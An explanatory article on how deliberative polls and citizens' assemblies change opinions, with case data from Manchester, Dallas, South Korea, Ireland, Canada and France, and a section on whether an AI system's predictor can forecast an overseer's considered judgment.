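# How deliberation changes opinions, and whether the considered answer can be predicted

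## What a deliberative poll measures, and the prediction problem it raises

A deliberative poll surveys the same representative sample of the public twice, before and after they read about the subject, discuss it in groups and question experts. Before a weekend of deliberation in Houston, 51 percent of a sample of the local electric utility's customers thought the company should use more renewable energy, such as wind and solar power. Afterwards 76 percent did, according to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998).

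James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, proposed the method in 1988. Researchers have since run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*. Each poll yields two answers per person. The *initial answer* is what someone says when first asked, and the *considered judgment* is what the same person says after a stated process of study and discussion. The difference between them matters to anyone who uses polls to learn what the public wants. It also matters for AI systems designed to check with a human before acting, because a system that guesses the human's reply instead of waiting for it has to guess either the initial answer or the considered judgment.

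### From the first survey to the second

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe it almost hour by hour in *Considered Opinions*.

Interviewers approached a random sample of electors across forty parliamentary constituencies and got answers from 869 of them, a response rate of 74 percent. Random selection gives everyone a known chance of taking part, which lets the researchers attach a margin of error to the result. They could not do that with volunteers. The first survey included forty-nine questions on crime policy, most of them on five-point scales. After it was over, the interviewer invited respondents to a weekend in Manchester, with the hotel and expenses paid, £50 and a chance of being on television. Respondents therefore gave their initial answers before they knew there would be a discussion.

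Of the 869 people, 301 attended. The researchers checked whether those who gave up a weekend to talk about crime differed from those who stayed at home. They found no significant difference on most of 102 items, but on five of the eight factual questions the participants were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to know the answer.

Those who accept the invitation receive briefing materials that lay out the main proposals and the arguments for and against each. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue typically checks the materials for balance and accuracy, according to *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005). In the weeks before the event, participants start following news about the topic and raising it with family and colleagues because they know they will soon be discussing it, possibly on camera. Fishkin and Luskin count all of this as part of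 the treatment, but concede that it is lopsided because people mostly talk to others like themselves.

The organisers try to correct for that on site. They randomly assign participants to groups of ten to twenty, so that people hear opinions they would rarely encounter at home. A trained moderator encourages quiet members to speak, keeps talkative ones from dominating and makes sure the group discusses every main argument in the briefing. Each group also drafts questions for plenary sessions, where experts and politicians with opposing views answer them. In Manchester, the small groups met for five and a half hours, and participants questioned experts and members of parliament for another five.

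Then everyone answers the original policy questions again, in private. The groups reach no verdict, and their members only need to agree on which questions to put to the panel. Fishkin and Luskin think answering in private may limit the pressure to conform, which is one reason they resist comparisons with juries.

Many deliberative polls add a control group of people who answer the same questions at the same time without deliberating. If participants' views on crime soften in a month when newspapers are full of wrongful convictions, the control group shows how much everyone else's views softened. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, a poll of October 2025, compared the answers of 202 participants from across the United States with those of 273 controls, and the answers of 52 participants from Colorado with those of 67 controls. The controls are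 usually a separate random sample, and people are not randomly assigned to deliberate or not. Luskin and colleagues therefore class the design as a quasi-experiment, though they regard a well-drawn separate sample as very close to random assignment. Some control groups answer only the second survey, which can show a shift in the average but not how many individuals would have changed their answers anyway.

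Some events called deliberative polls depart from the standard design. Hall, Wilson and Newman (2011), in *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll*, studied a one-day version in Idaho on energy policy. The organisers posted surveys to 2,000 randomly selected citizens, 504 replied, and 61 attended. Dropout at each stage can make an initially random sample much less random.

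Organisers also pick the members of a citizens' assembly by lot, but these members meet repeatedly over weeks or months, while a deliberative poll usually takes a weekend. (Both are minipublics, the general word for bodies of citizens meant to mirror a population.) Assembly members produce recommendations and settle them by vote, under majority rule or a higher threshold. A deliberative poll produces a table of percentages, and a 52 to 48 split on a question is a perfectly good result. Forecasting a deliberative poll therefore means predicting a few hundred private answers to questions whose wording is known in advance, whereas forecasting an assembly means predicting a collective decision on a text that its members may not have written yet.

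### What the second answer stands for

Fishkin's claim for deliberative polling is about a hypothetical public. An ordinary poll records what people think now, while a deliberative poll, Luskin and colleagues write, should show what the public would think if it thought about the issues more seriously and knew more about them. *America in One Room*, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's series of national polls in the United States, aims to show what Americans would think if they could weigh the options "under good conditions".

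Fishkin and Luskin define good conditions for deliberation. Discussion should be informed, with arguments backed by reasonably accurate facts, and balanced, with arguments met by counter-arguments. Participants should be willing to listen, treat one another with respect, and judge arguments on their merits, whoever makes them. Every view held by a significant part of the population should get attention. Fishkin and Luskin stress that these procedural rules demand little, since nobody has to reason from a particular philosophical premise. They compare a deliberative poll to John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, except that a deliberative poll can actually be carried out.

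The claim holds only if the weekend, rather than something in the news, caused the change, and if the rest of the public would have changed in the same way under the same treatment. Fishkin and Luskin set out both requirements. They also admit that they don't know which ingredient produces the change, whether the briefing, the moderators, the mixed groups or the weeks of anticipation. Somebody had to choose what "good conditions" would include, and different choices might have produced different judgments.

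Fishkin thinks a deliberative poll is worth the money even if opinion doesn't change. The British public-participation charity Involve, in *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, quotes his reason from his 2009 book *When the People Speak*. If people want a policy but have never weighed it against the alternatives, he writes, then "there is a kind of deliberative discount" on their opinion. The opinion still counts, since people do hold it, but it counts for less until it has survived good information and serious opposition. On this view, 60 percent support after the weekend counts for more than 60 percent before it.

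Some people give an initial answer without having an opinion on the issue. Hall and colleagues cite experiments from the 1980s in which a large share of respondents gave their views on issues that the researchers had made up. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers nonattitudes. When a respondent gives one, there is no earlier opinion for deliberation to change.

### Net change and gross change

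"Opinion moved" can mean two things. *Net change* is the shift in a group's average or percentage between the two surveys. *Gross change* is how much individuals move in either direction, including moves that cancel out in the average. Suppose five people rate a proposal from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), with 3 as neutral.

| Person | Initial answer | Considered judgment | Move |
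|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Eve | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

Net change is zero because the average stayed the same, but all five people moved, so gross change on the simplest count is 100 percent. Luskin and colleagues also use two stricter counts. The first is the share of people who change sides, counting moves into or out of neutrality, which here is three in five (Ben, Carla and Dev). The second is the share who move from one side to the opposite side, which here is one in five (Ben).

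In Manchester, average opinion barely moved even though many participants changed their answers. Average support for the death penalty for some crimes went from 3.80 on the five-point scale before the weekend to 3.79 after it, yet only 58 percent of participants gave exactly the same answer both times. About 21 percent changed sides, and 8 percent crossed over completely. Even more participants changed their answers on the presumption of innocence, where only 45 percent repeated their answer while the average went from 2.66 to 2.64.

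These figures complicate the deliberative discount a little. Average support for the death penalty was the same after the weekend as before, but many participants changed their opinions.

Two sceptical positions about deliberation also differ in how much gross change they allow. Some political scientists hold that ordinary people, by relying on cues such as which party backs a policy, already reach the opinions they would hold if they were well informed. If so, there should be little gross change. Others make the weaker claim that individuals make errors that cancel out across a population, which allows any amount of gross change as long as net change stays near zero. The death penalty figures are hard to reconcile with the first view but consistent with the second.

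Gross change can overstate the effect of deliberation, though, because people give different answers to the same survey question on different days even when nothing has happened in between. Fishkin and Luskin acknowledge that some of the individual movement could be random in this way. The 42 percent who changed their answer on the death penalty are therefore an upper limit on the share whom deliberation moved on that question. Finding out how far below that limit the true share lies requires a control group that answers both surveys.

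### Predicting an overseer's answer

Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electric utilities polled their customers in this way. *Listening to Customers*, an account of those polls, reports that neither the utilities nor their regulators had anticipated the results. Both knew the customers and had a financial or policy stake in the results. Knowing whether any person or model could have predicted them better would be useful outside polling.

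Suppose an AI system that acts on someone's behalf is built to be cautious. It acts on its own in familiar situations, but when a situation is unlike those it has handled before, it stops and asks its *overseer*, a person or team. Ordinary people seem to like this arrangement. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a deliberative poll about AI agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of agents in high-stakes medical and financial work, but more open to them with safeguards such as having to get approval before finalising an action.

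However, asking is slow, because the overseer may be asleep or busy with other requests. One remedy is a *predictor*, a model that learns from the overseer's past answers and forecasts the next one. The system acts on high-confidence forecasts and asks the overseer about the rest.

A predictor needs a *target answer*, which its builders train it to match and score it against. The choice of target hardly matters for a question the overseer has already thought through, because the initial answer and the considered judgment will mostly be the same. But the system asks precisely when a situation is new. Suppose it manages a company's servers and asks whether to move old customer records to a cheaper provider abroad. The overseer says yes when asked in a corridor, but no after spending an afternoon on the contract with a colleague from the legal department. (Deliberation could as easily turn a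 nervous refusal into consent.) A predictor that outputs "yes" here matches the initial answer but not the considered one, and making it more accurate can't make it match both.

The size of the problem depends on how often the two answers differ. If they differ on a share *d* of questions, a predictor that forecasts every initial answer perfectly will match the considered judgment on a share 1 − *d*, and the same holds in reverse. On the Manchester death penalty question, a perfect forecast of each participant's initial answer would have matched the considered judgment 58 percent of the time on the five-point scale. Counting only participants who ended up on the opposite side, the forecast would have failed for just 8 percent. An overseer approving an AI system's actions usually chooses between yes and no, so the second figure may be the closer guide, though it comes from citizens discussing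 crime and not from a professional judging a technical request. Either way, the relevant quantity is gross change. The utilities wanted to know what their customers would think on average, so errors about individual customers could cancel out, but they can't when a predictor stands in for one overseer.

Real predictors are far from perfect even on initial answers. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that AI respondents did a poor job of reproducing the human results of three of the centre's own surveys.

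Before training a predictor, its builder has to specify the target. Predicting an initial answer requires fixing the question's wording, and predicting a considered judgment requires fixing the process that leads to it. Wording can change the initial answer substantially. In *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, the polling analyst G. Elliott Morris (2026) found that 76 percent of Americans favoured a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants, while 45 percent favoured "amnesty" for essentially the same people. A considered judgment depends on how long the overseer studies the matter, with which documents, and with whom.

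## How far opinions move in deliberative polls

Deliberation can change people's answers a little on one question and a lot on another, even when the same people answer both after the same weekend. Among Republicans at one American event, support for a policy fell from a large majority to a minority in four days. In a South Korean poll on nuclear power, the balance between the two sides hardly changed in three months.

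### Crime: Manchester, 1994

Luskin and colleagues published the Manchester results for every policy question, including those on which opinion did not change. They compared the participants' average answers before and after the weekend on 52 items, 49 about policy and three about disputed facts, such as whether prison hardens criminals. The average shifted by a statistically significant amount on 35 of the 52 items (67 percent). If nobody's views had changed, chance would have produced two or three such shifts.

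The table shows selected results. Scores run from 1 to 5, with 5 the strongest support. The last column leaves out moves into or out of neutrality.

| Proposal | Average before | Average after | Gave a different answer | Moved to the opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 | 64.7% | 12.3% |
| Let courts take note of a suspect's silence | 3.39 | 2.96 | 59.7% | 26.4% |
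| Protect the right to silence in police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 | 60.0% | 26.2% |
| Imprison only dangerous criminals | 3.07 | 3.44 | 61.7% | 28.9% |
| Just warn a child caught burgling for the first time | 3.24 | 3.60 | 63.0% | 23.4% |
| Teach children right from wrong | 4.57 | 4.72 | 33.0% | 2.0% |
| Hold fewer jury trials | 3.04 | 3.12 | 58.3% | 16.6% |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 | 51.0% | 10.2% |
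| Make life sentences last for life | 4.48 | 4.45 | 38.0% | 5.5% |

The averages in the last three rows did not change significantly.

Luskin and colleagues found that participants became less keen on punishment, with significant shifts in that direction on twelve of the sixteen items on the subject. Support for stiffer sentences fell from 4.18 to 3.79, still well above the midpoint. Support for suspects' rights grew on six of nine items. Participants also lost some faith in policing and neighbourhood watch schemes, and put more weight on parents and school discipline. When they had to pick the most effective ways of reducing crime, they ranked cutting unemployment and poverty much lower than before.

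The largest move on any five-point scale was 0.49, on sending more offenders to prison. Luskin and colleagues think a shift of a full point would be close to the most one could ever see. Someone who starts in the middle can move only two points, many people are already near the answer they will end up with, and moves in opposite directions cancel out. Much smaller shifts can be statistically significant. With about 300 people answering twice, a change of 0.13 on whether prison hardens criminals was enough.

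Gross change was much larger. On a typical item, more than half the participants gave a different answer the second time, and 10 to 15 percent switched sides. The simplest prediction is the *no-change forecast*, which assumes that each person's considered judgment will equal the initial answer. In Manchester it would have predicted the exact answer for 35 to 67 percent of participants, depending on the item. It would have been wrong by a full reversal much less often, since 71 to 98 percent of participants did not switch sides.

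The no-change forecast would have worked best on items about family and morality, and worst on several about prison, court procedure and young offenders. Luskin and colleagues suggest that people already had well-formed views on family, whereas few had thought much about why suspects are allowed to stay silent. If that's right, initial answers are a poorer guide to considered answers on unfamiliar questions, which are the ones a cautious AI system would consult its overseer about.

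Some of this movement may have had nothing to do with deliberation. Luskin and colleagues argue that the share of people who cross over can hardly exceed 30 percent. Their illustration assumes that 80 percent of people start on one side or the other and that 30 percent of those choose their side at random each time. Half of the random choosers would land on the opposite side at the second survey, so 12 percent of the sample would cross over by chance (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12), about as many as on a typical Manchester item. The share who choose at random is assumed for the sake of argument and could be far lower, but Manchester had no control group to settle the question. The shifts in the averages are harder to explain this way, because people who answer at random both times don't all move in the same direction.

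### Five national issues: Dallas, 2019

The best-known recent results come from the first *America in One Room* poll, held in Dallas from 19 to 22 September 2019, shortly before the presidential primaries. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report that 526 registered voters attended and 523 completed the weekend. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them from its standing national panel, whose members it selects by probability sampling. A control group of 844 registered voters from the same panel answered essentially the same questions before and after the weekend.

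Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). These were among the largest movements:

| Proposal | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 79% → 40% in favour | 63% → 78% against |
| Admit fewer refugees | 65% → 34% in favour | 58% → 75% against |
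| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 36% → 61% in favour | 89% → 95% in favour |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a 12-country trade agreement | 23% → 62% in favour | 66% → 88% in favour |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act ("Obamacare") | 69% → 48% in favour | 76% → 80% against |
| Rejoin the nuclear agreement with Iran | 63% → 41% against | 78% → 83% in favour |
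| Give every newborn a government bond, to cash in at 18 | 15% → 5% in favour | 62% → 21% in favour |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 63% → 71% against | 82% → 59% in favour |
| Enrol everyone in a more generous Medicare | 63% → 66% against | 70% → 56% in favour |

Republicans accounted for most of the change on immigration, and Democrats for most of the change on costly social programmes. According to Fishkin and colleagues, Democrats worried about paying for some of these proposals when the national debt was already high, and about setting one minimum wage for places with very different living costs. On some questions both parties barely moved. Democrats' average rating for taxing capital gains like wages went from 6.35 to 6.49, and Republicans' went from 4.61 to 4.58.

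Percentages make some of the shifts look larger than the average ratings do. On sending undocumented immigrants home, the average Republican rating fell from 7.9 to 5.3. That is a large drop, about a quarter of the scale, but it left the average near neutral and still slightly on the side of support. The percentage in favour halved partly because it counts only people above the midpoint, so someone who moves from 6 to 5 no longer counts as a supporter. The 60 percent of Republicans who did not favour the policy afterwards include people who rated it at the midpoint.

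The detailed results also cover only 26 of the 47 proposals, those that met a definition of extreme partisan polarisation. A proposal qualified if at least 15 percent of one party started at one end of the scale and at least 15 percent of the other party started at the opposite end, and if most members of each party who took a position were on the same side as their party's extreme. The two parties' average ratings moved significantly closer together on 19 of the 26, including the trade agreement, on which the gap barely narrowed but both parties ended up in favour. They moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21. Across the full questionnaire, deliberation brought the parties significantly closer on 24 of the 47 proposals, about half. Parties that start far apart have more room to converge, so the 26 were likely to show more movement.

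People who began at the extremes also moved a long way. Republicans who had given the return-home proposal a 10 gave it 6.6 on average afterwards. Some of that fall would have happened without deliberation, because people's answers vary from one survey to the next and someone at 10 can only stay there or go down. Comparing participants with controls who started at the same extremes accounts for this, and on all 26 proposals the gap between the two extremes narrowed significantly more among participants. Average ratings for all party members in the control group hardly changed over the same weeks.

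### Two reactors: South Korea, 2017

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after campaigning on a promise to scrap two unfinished nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. He suspended construction, handed the decision to a citizens' panel and promised to accept its verdict, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2017). A state commission ran four rounds of surveys, beginning with telephone interviews of 20,006 people, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects, describes the later stages. The commission invited 500 people, and 478 came to an orientation on 16 September. Later that month, each received a 70-page sourcebook, and the two opposing camps supplied half of its chapters. The panel held its final deliberation from 13 to 15 October.

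The result went against the president's promise. Jung (2017) reported in *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* that, of the 471 people who voted, 59.5 percent wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5 percent wanted to abandon them.

Most of the visible movement came from people who had been undecided, rather than from people changing their minds. *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports that about 130 panel members were undecided before the final three days and about 13 afterwards. Among those who chose a side, support for finishing the reactors was 57.0 percent in the commission's first survey, then 59.3 percent and finally 59.2 percent.

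These figures imply that over the final weekend, support for finishing the reactors rose from a little over 40 percent of the whole panel to nearly 60 percent, while support for abandoning them rose from about 30 percent to about 40. Both sides gained from the undecided. Kim and colleagues write that the undecided came to support finishing the reactors. Most did, but if few other people switched sides, the undecided split roughly three to two, about the same ratio as among people who already had an opinion.

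If a forecaster had dropped the undecided from the first survey and predicted that the remaining 57 to 43 split would hold, the forecast would have missed the final result by two and a half points. But the forecaster would have had little basis for predicting how any particular undecided person would decide. The overall split can also stay steady while people switch sides in both directions, as happened on the death penalty in Manchester.

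A little over half of the panel's members still wanted the country to rely less on nuclear energy, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. Inferring members' views on energy policy from their vote on the two reactors would therefore have been wrong for many of them.

### Counting across many polls

These three polls produced quite different amounts of change. Han, Fishkin and Luskin's *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change* reviewed 22 deliberative polls from around the world on a variety of issues, and found that statistically significant net change was "far more rule than exception", though it varied across issues and settings. Luskin and colleagues had come to much the same view when only 18 polls existed, writing that every one showed considerable gross change on almost all the attitude items and considerable net change on most.

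Net change and gross change don't show whether people's opinions shift by similar amounts, which matters for prediction. If everyone's support for a policy rises by one point, anyone who knows the average shift can work out each person's new answer from the old one. If the same average shift comes from some people's support rising sharply while others' falls, knowing the average helps much less.

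Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, call this reshuffling *opinion mixing*. They study it in the two Meta Community Forums of 2022 and 2023, online deliberative polls with 6,342 and 1,529 participants. They measure it with Kendall's rank correlation. In its simplest form, this is the number of pairs of participants who keep their order (the one who was more in favour before is still more in favour afterwards) minus the number who reverse it, divided by the total number of pairs. A value of 1 means everyone kept their place in the ranking, and a value near 0 means the old ranking does not help predict the new one.

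In the earlier example, Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Eve make ten pairs. Six pairs keep their order, two reverse because Ben overtakes Carla and Dev, and two end in a tie. The correlation is (6 − 2) / 10 = 0.4, even though the group's average did not change. If all five had become half a point keener, the average would have risen and the correlation would have been 1.

### Whether the shifts lean one way

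If deliberation reliably pushed people to the left or right, its results would be easier to predict, but the method would be harder to defend. Critics on both the left and the right have been suspicious of it. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, thought that many advocates of deliberation really wanted particular policies. Dean Baker, a progressive economist, dismissed a 2010 series of public forums on the American budget as propaganda.

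Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, tested whether opinions tended to move in a particular direction across deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark. They used 65 survey statements on which opinion had changed significantly. Coders who did not know the hypotheses rated how liberal or conservative each statement was and scored it on four other values. If deliberation pushes people to the left, liberal statements should gain support and conservative ones should lose it, so the liberalism score should correlate positively with the change in support.

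The correlation was 0.02, which is almost zero. Statements with a cosmopolitan outlook, meaning one that favours cooperation between countries, did tend to gain support, but the correlation was only 0.21. Gastil and colleagues also report weaker tendencies towards equality (0.17) and towards collective over individual responsibility (0.11), both at a looser standard of significance. The last probably shouldn't count, because with 65 statements a correlation of at least 0.11 would occur by chance about one time in five on the one-sided test they used, which misses even the looser standard.

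The near-zero figure for liberalism doesn't prove neutrality either, because a sample of 65 statements can reliably detect only medium or large effects, as Gastil and colleagues acknowledge. Opinions also moved in a liberal direction on statements about how the world works and in a conservative direction on policy recommendations. These two shifts might cancel out, though neither was statistically significant.

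The individual polls are consistent with deliberation having no general lean to the left or right. In Manchester, participants became more protective of suspects' rights, but also keener on firm school discipline and less inclined to blame crime on poverty. In Dallas, they moved to the left on immigration and to the right on the minimum wage. A forecaster who expected deliberation to favour one political side would have been wrong about half the time in these examples. The direction seems to depend on the question, and probably on which facts and arguments were new to participants.

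### Famous cases and willing participants

Deliberative polls with large shifts get more attention, so anyone who learns about the method from the famous cases will expect opinions to move more than they usually do. Houston's 25-point jump in support for renewable energy, for example, is more likely to be retold than Manchester's unchanged view of jury trials.

The published record can make opinion changes in deliberative polls seem more common than they are. When Gastil and colleagues collected their 65 statements, Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy had posted only the survey items that changed significantly. They acknowledge that their data can't show how often deliberation changes opinion. The Dallas results focus on polarised proposals, which has a similar effect. Han and colleagues' review of 22 polls provides better evidence because it looks beyond a few well-known results.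 But two of its three authors helped develop the method, and 22 is a small fraction of the polls held so far. Organisers also choose the topics, and they have little reason to pay for a weekend of deliberation on a question that everyone already understands.

Manchester is the most useful of these cases for estimating how often averages move, because Luskin and colleagues reported both the 35 items that moved and the 17 that didn't. It was also the first poll of its kind, so nobody could have picked it from a long series for its results. But the finding that about two in three items moved comes from one poll about crime in 1994, so it is only a rough guide to other subjects.

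The Manchester participants resembled the people who stayed at home in most respects, including their initial opinions about crime. Both groups averaged 4.18 on stiffer sentences, and they averaged 3.80 and 3.75 on the death penalty. They differed significantly on 14 items, when about five would be expected by chance. For example, the participants were somewhat more open to legalising soft drugs, averaging 2.71 against 2.45. Luskin and colleagues note that opinions changed over the weekend by distinctly more than these initial differences.

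Even if participants and those who declined start with similar opinions, one group may change their minds more easily than the other. Luskin and colleagues name this as one of the biases that worried them most, but a survey taken before the event can't measure it directly, and those who declined never deliberated. People who give up a weekend to hear other views may be unusually willing to revise their own, in which case the polls overstate how far the general public would move. But the Manchester participants started out better informed. Luskin and colleagues argue that this left them with less to learn, and so probably made the effect of deliberation look smaller than it would have been in a typical sample.

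## What citizens' assemblies decide, and how the wider public then votes

Some governments have held referendums on what a citizens' assembly recommended. These allow a comparison that deliberative polls rarely offer, between the few people who spent months on a question and the millions of voters who didn't. The two groups can disagree sharply. In Ontario, 92 percent of an assembly's members voted to put a new electoral system to the public, and 37 percent of voters then supported it.

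Citizens' assemblies provide limited evidence of how deliberation changes minds. Most publish a final vote but no matched survey from before and after, so outsiders can't tell how many members would have voted the same way before deliberating. Like a medical case report, an assembly can show that an outcome is possible but not how common it is, and it rarely establishes the cause. Governments also choose which recommendations go to a referendum, so the cases below are not a random sample of assemblies.

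| Assembly and proposal | Members' vote | Public vote in favour | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland: end the constitutional ban on abortion | 79–12 against keeping the ban in full (87%); 51–38 for letting parliament legislate (57%) | 66.4% (May 2018) | Over 50% | Passed |
| British Columbia: adopt the single transferable vote | 146–7 (95%) | 57.7% (May 2005) | 60% | Failed |
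| British Columbia: second referendum on the same system | No new vote | 39.1% (May 2009) | 60% | Failed |
| Ontario: adopt mixed member proportional voting | 94–8 (92%) | 36.9% (October 2007) | 60% | Failed |

The last column depends partly on the voting rules. In 2005, most voters in British Columbia supported their assembly's proposal, but it still failed. The same result would have passed in Ireland, where a constitutional amendment needs only a simple majority of the votes cast.

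### Ireland: abortion, 2016 to 2018

Since 1983, Ireland's constitution had given "the unborn" a right to life equal to the mother's, which ruled out abortion in almost all circumstances. An assembly of 99 citizens studied the issue over five weekends and voted on the last one, in April 2017.

The Citizens' Assembly (2017) used a sequence of secret ballots in which each result determined the next question, and members revised the wording of two ballots before voting on them. They first decided, by 79 to 12, not to keep the constitutional article in full. They then voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend it rather than delete it, and 51 to 38 to replace it with a provision that explicitly authorised parliament to legislate. If six members had switched sides on the second ballot, the assembly would have recommended deletion, and members might never have reached the third question. Forecasting the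 outcome would therefore have required predicting the sequence of ballots as well as members' opinions.

On the final day, 64 percent of members recommended that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reasons. Among those who did, 48 percent wanted a time limit of 12 weeks, 44 percent wanted 22 weeks, and 8 percent wanted no limit.

In the referendum of May 2018, voters decided whether to replace the article with one sentence: "Provision may be made by law for the regulation of termination of pregnancy." According to referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-sixth Amendment of the Constitution Bill 2018*, 1,429,981 voted in favour and 723,632 against, on a turnout of 64 percent.

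The public and the assembly agreed on the direction of change, but no single assembly figure predicted the size of the public majority. The assembly's 64 percent is close to the public's 66.4 percent, but it answered a different question, about which abortions should be lawful. The third ballot was nearest to the text that went to the voters, and the winning side had 57 percent. That is still a poor comparison, because many of the 38 members who lost that vote had also voted against keeping the ban. The first ballot was closest to a plain vote for or against the existing article, and 87 percent voted against it.

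Pollsters who asked the voters themselves did much better. Ipsos MRBI (2018) had 4,501 randomly selected people fill in a mock ballot paper as they left polling stations, and 67.65 percent of them marked Yes, 1.25 points above the actual result.

### British Columbia and Ontario: electoral reform, 2004 to 2007

Both Canadian provinces elected their legislatures by first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district wins its only seat. A party can win most of the seats with well under half of the votes. Each province asked an assembly whether to replace the system, and promised a referendum if the assembly recommended a change.

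British Columbia's assembly had 160 randomly selected members, according to Participedia. They spent the first months of 2004 learning about electoral systems, then held fifty public hearings with 383 presentations and received 1,603 written submissions. In October they compared two alternatives to the existing system. Under mixed member proportional voting, people vote once for a local candidate and once for a party, and extra seats bring each party's total closer to its share of the vote. Under the single transferable vote, people rank candidates in districts that elect several members, and votes that a candidate can't use pass to the voter's next choice. Members preferred the single transferable vote by 123 to 31, then chose it over the existing system by 142 to 11 and recommended it by 146 to 7.

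Ratner explains in *The BC Citizens' Assembly* that the government required 60 percent support for the referendum to pass. The proposal got 57.7 percent.

Ontario's assembly, with one member from each of the province's 103 electoral districts, chose mixed member proportional (MMP), the system that British Columbia's assembly had rejected. In a ballot among the alternatives, 78 members voted for MMP and eight for the single transferable vote, according to *Fear, fact and fiction* by FairVote, an American group that campaigns for electoral reform. In April 2007 the assembly voted 94 to 8 to send the proposal to voters, as Santucci (2007) reported for FairVote in *Ontario will vote on MMP*.

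That last vote overstates how much the members liked the proposal. In the previous ballot, 16 of them chose first past the post over the proposal, so several members who preferred the old system must have voted to let the public decide. Even so, about five in six members favoured the change, compared with only 36.9 percent of voters in October.

The two assemblies endorsed their proposals by almost the same margin, yet public support differed by 21 points. This gap is harder to attribute to differences between the provinces or the proposed voting systems because support also changed within British Columbia. Voters there decided again in 2009 on the system their assembly had recommended in 2004, and support fell to 39.1 percent from 57.7 percent in the first referendum. A forecast based on the assembly's vote would have been the same both times.

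An assembly's vote, like the second survey in a deliberative poll, reflects what people think after study, whereas a referendum records what they decide after an ordinary campaign, during which some read a good deal and others almost nothing. A prediction of 37 percent support would have been right about Ontario's referendum but very wrong about its assembly. The referendum result doesn't show that the assembly was wrong about what informed Ontarians would choose, because hardly any of the voters had studied the question as its members had. Whether the members' judgment should bind people who took no part is a separate matter.

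The chair of Ontario's assembly, George Thomson, seems to have anticipated the problem. In the Ontario Citizens' Assembly newsletter of May 2007, he urged readers to "learn, discuss and deliberate" before deciding. They had five months to do this, without moderators and alongside their other commitments.

### Two French conventions with surveys of their members

The French climate convention of 2019 and 2020 did not lead to a referendum, but researchers surveyed both its members and the public. The government asked citizens chosen by lot to propose ways of cutting France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level, "in a spirit of social justice". *Who Are the Citizens of the French Convention for Climate* (Fabre, Apouey and colleagues, 2021) compares members' answers on the first day with their answers at the fourth session, three months later. Only 28 of the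 159 members at the first session answered both times.

Respondents rated how desirable various policies were on a four-point scale with no neutral option. On six of the policies, including a tax on polluting freight and compulsory green menus in canteens, an average of 46 percent of respondents changed their answer, and 13 percent switched between approval and disapproval. On six others, half of the answers changed and 26 percent switched sides. The figures for the first six policies are close to what Luskin and colleagues found on a typical question in Manchester, although the scales differ.

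Average approval of the first six policies rose by 8 points, mostly because approval of building more densely in cities rose from 28 to 60 percent. Average approval of the other five rose by only about 3 points. The group was so small that the increase for denser building amounts to eight or nine people.

Respondents' opinions on the carbon tax hardened, mostly against it, even though the convention had a mandate to cut emissions. Three respondents strongly opposed the tax at the first session and eight at the fourth, while the number who strongly supported it rose from one to two.

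Fabre and colleagues believe that members' opinions changed more than they would have without the convention. As a benchmark, they use two surveys of about a thousand people each from the general public. Between the two surveys, approval of the same six policies moved by 4 points on average. The comparison is suggestive at best. The public surveys took place later, in spring and autumn 2020, and they can't measure gross change because they questioned different people each time.

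The public supported most of what the convention proposed. The clearest exception was a proposal to lower the motorway speed limit from 130 to 110 kilometres an hour. Members passed it with 59.7 percent of the votes cast, but only 26 percent of the public approved, according to a poll reported in Democracy International's *French Citizens want a referendum on climate measures*. In the same poll, 74 percent approved of compulsory energy renovation for private buildings. The speed limit had received far less support from members than their other proposals. Their vote was therefore a useful sign that the measure was contentious, even though most of the public took the opposite side.

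A second French convention, on the end of life, met for 27 days between December 2022 and April 2023. In February, 75 percent of the 167 members present supported allowing doctors or others to help someone die, and 19 percent opposed it, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors. The newspaper reported that opposition had risen to 23 percent in a March vote. In the final vote, 75.6 percent were in favour, according to Mehr Demokratie's *France legalises assisted dying following a citizens' assembly*.

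These totals hardly changed, yet more than half of the members who responded to an evaluation said they had changed their opinion during the process. Hoibian, Albérola and Taboury evaluated the convention for the research centre CRÉDOC and received answers from 123 members. Only about a quarter had settled on an opinion during the opening phase of hearings and testimony, while nearly half did so in the deliberation phase that followed.

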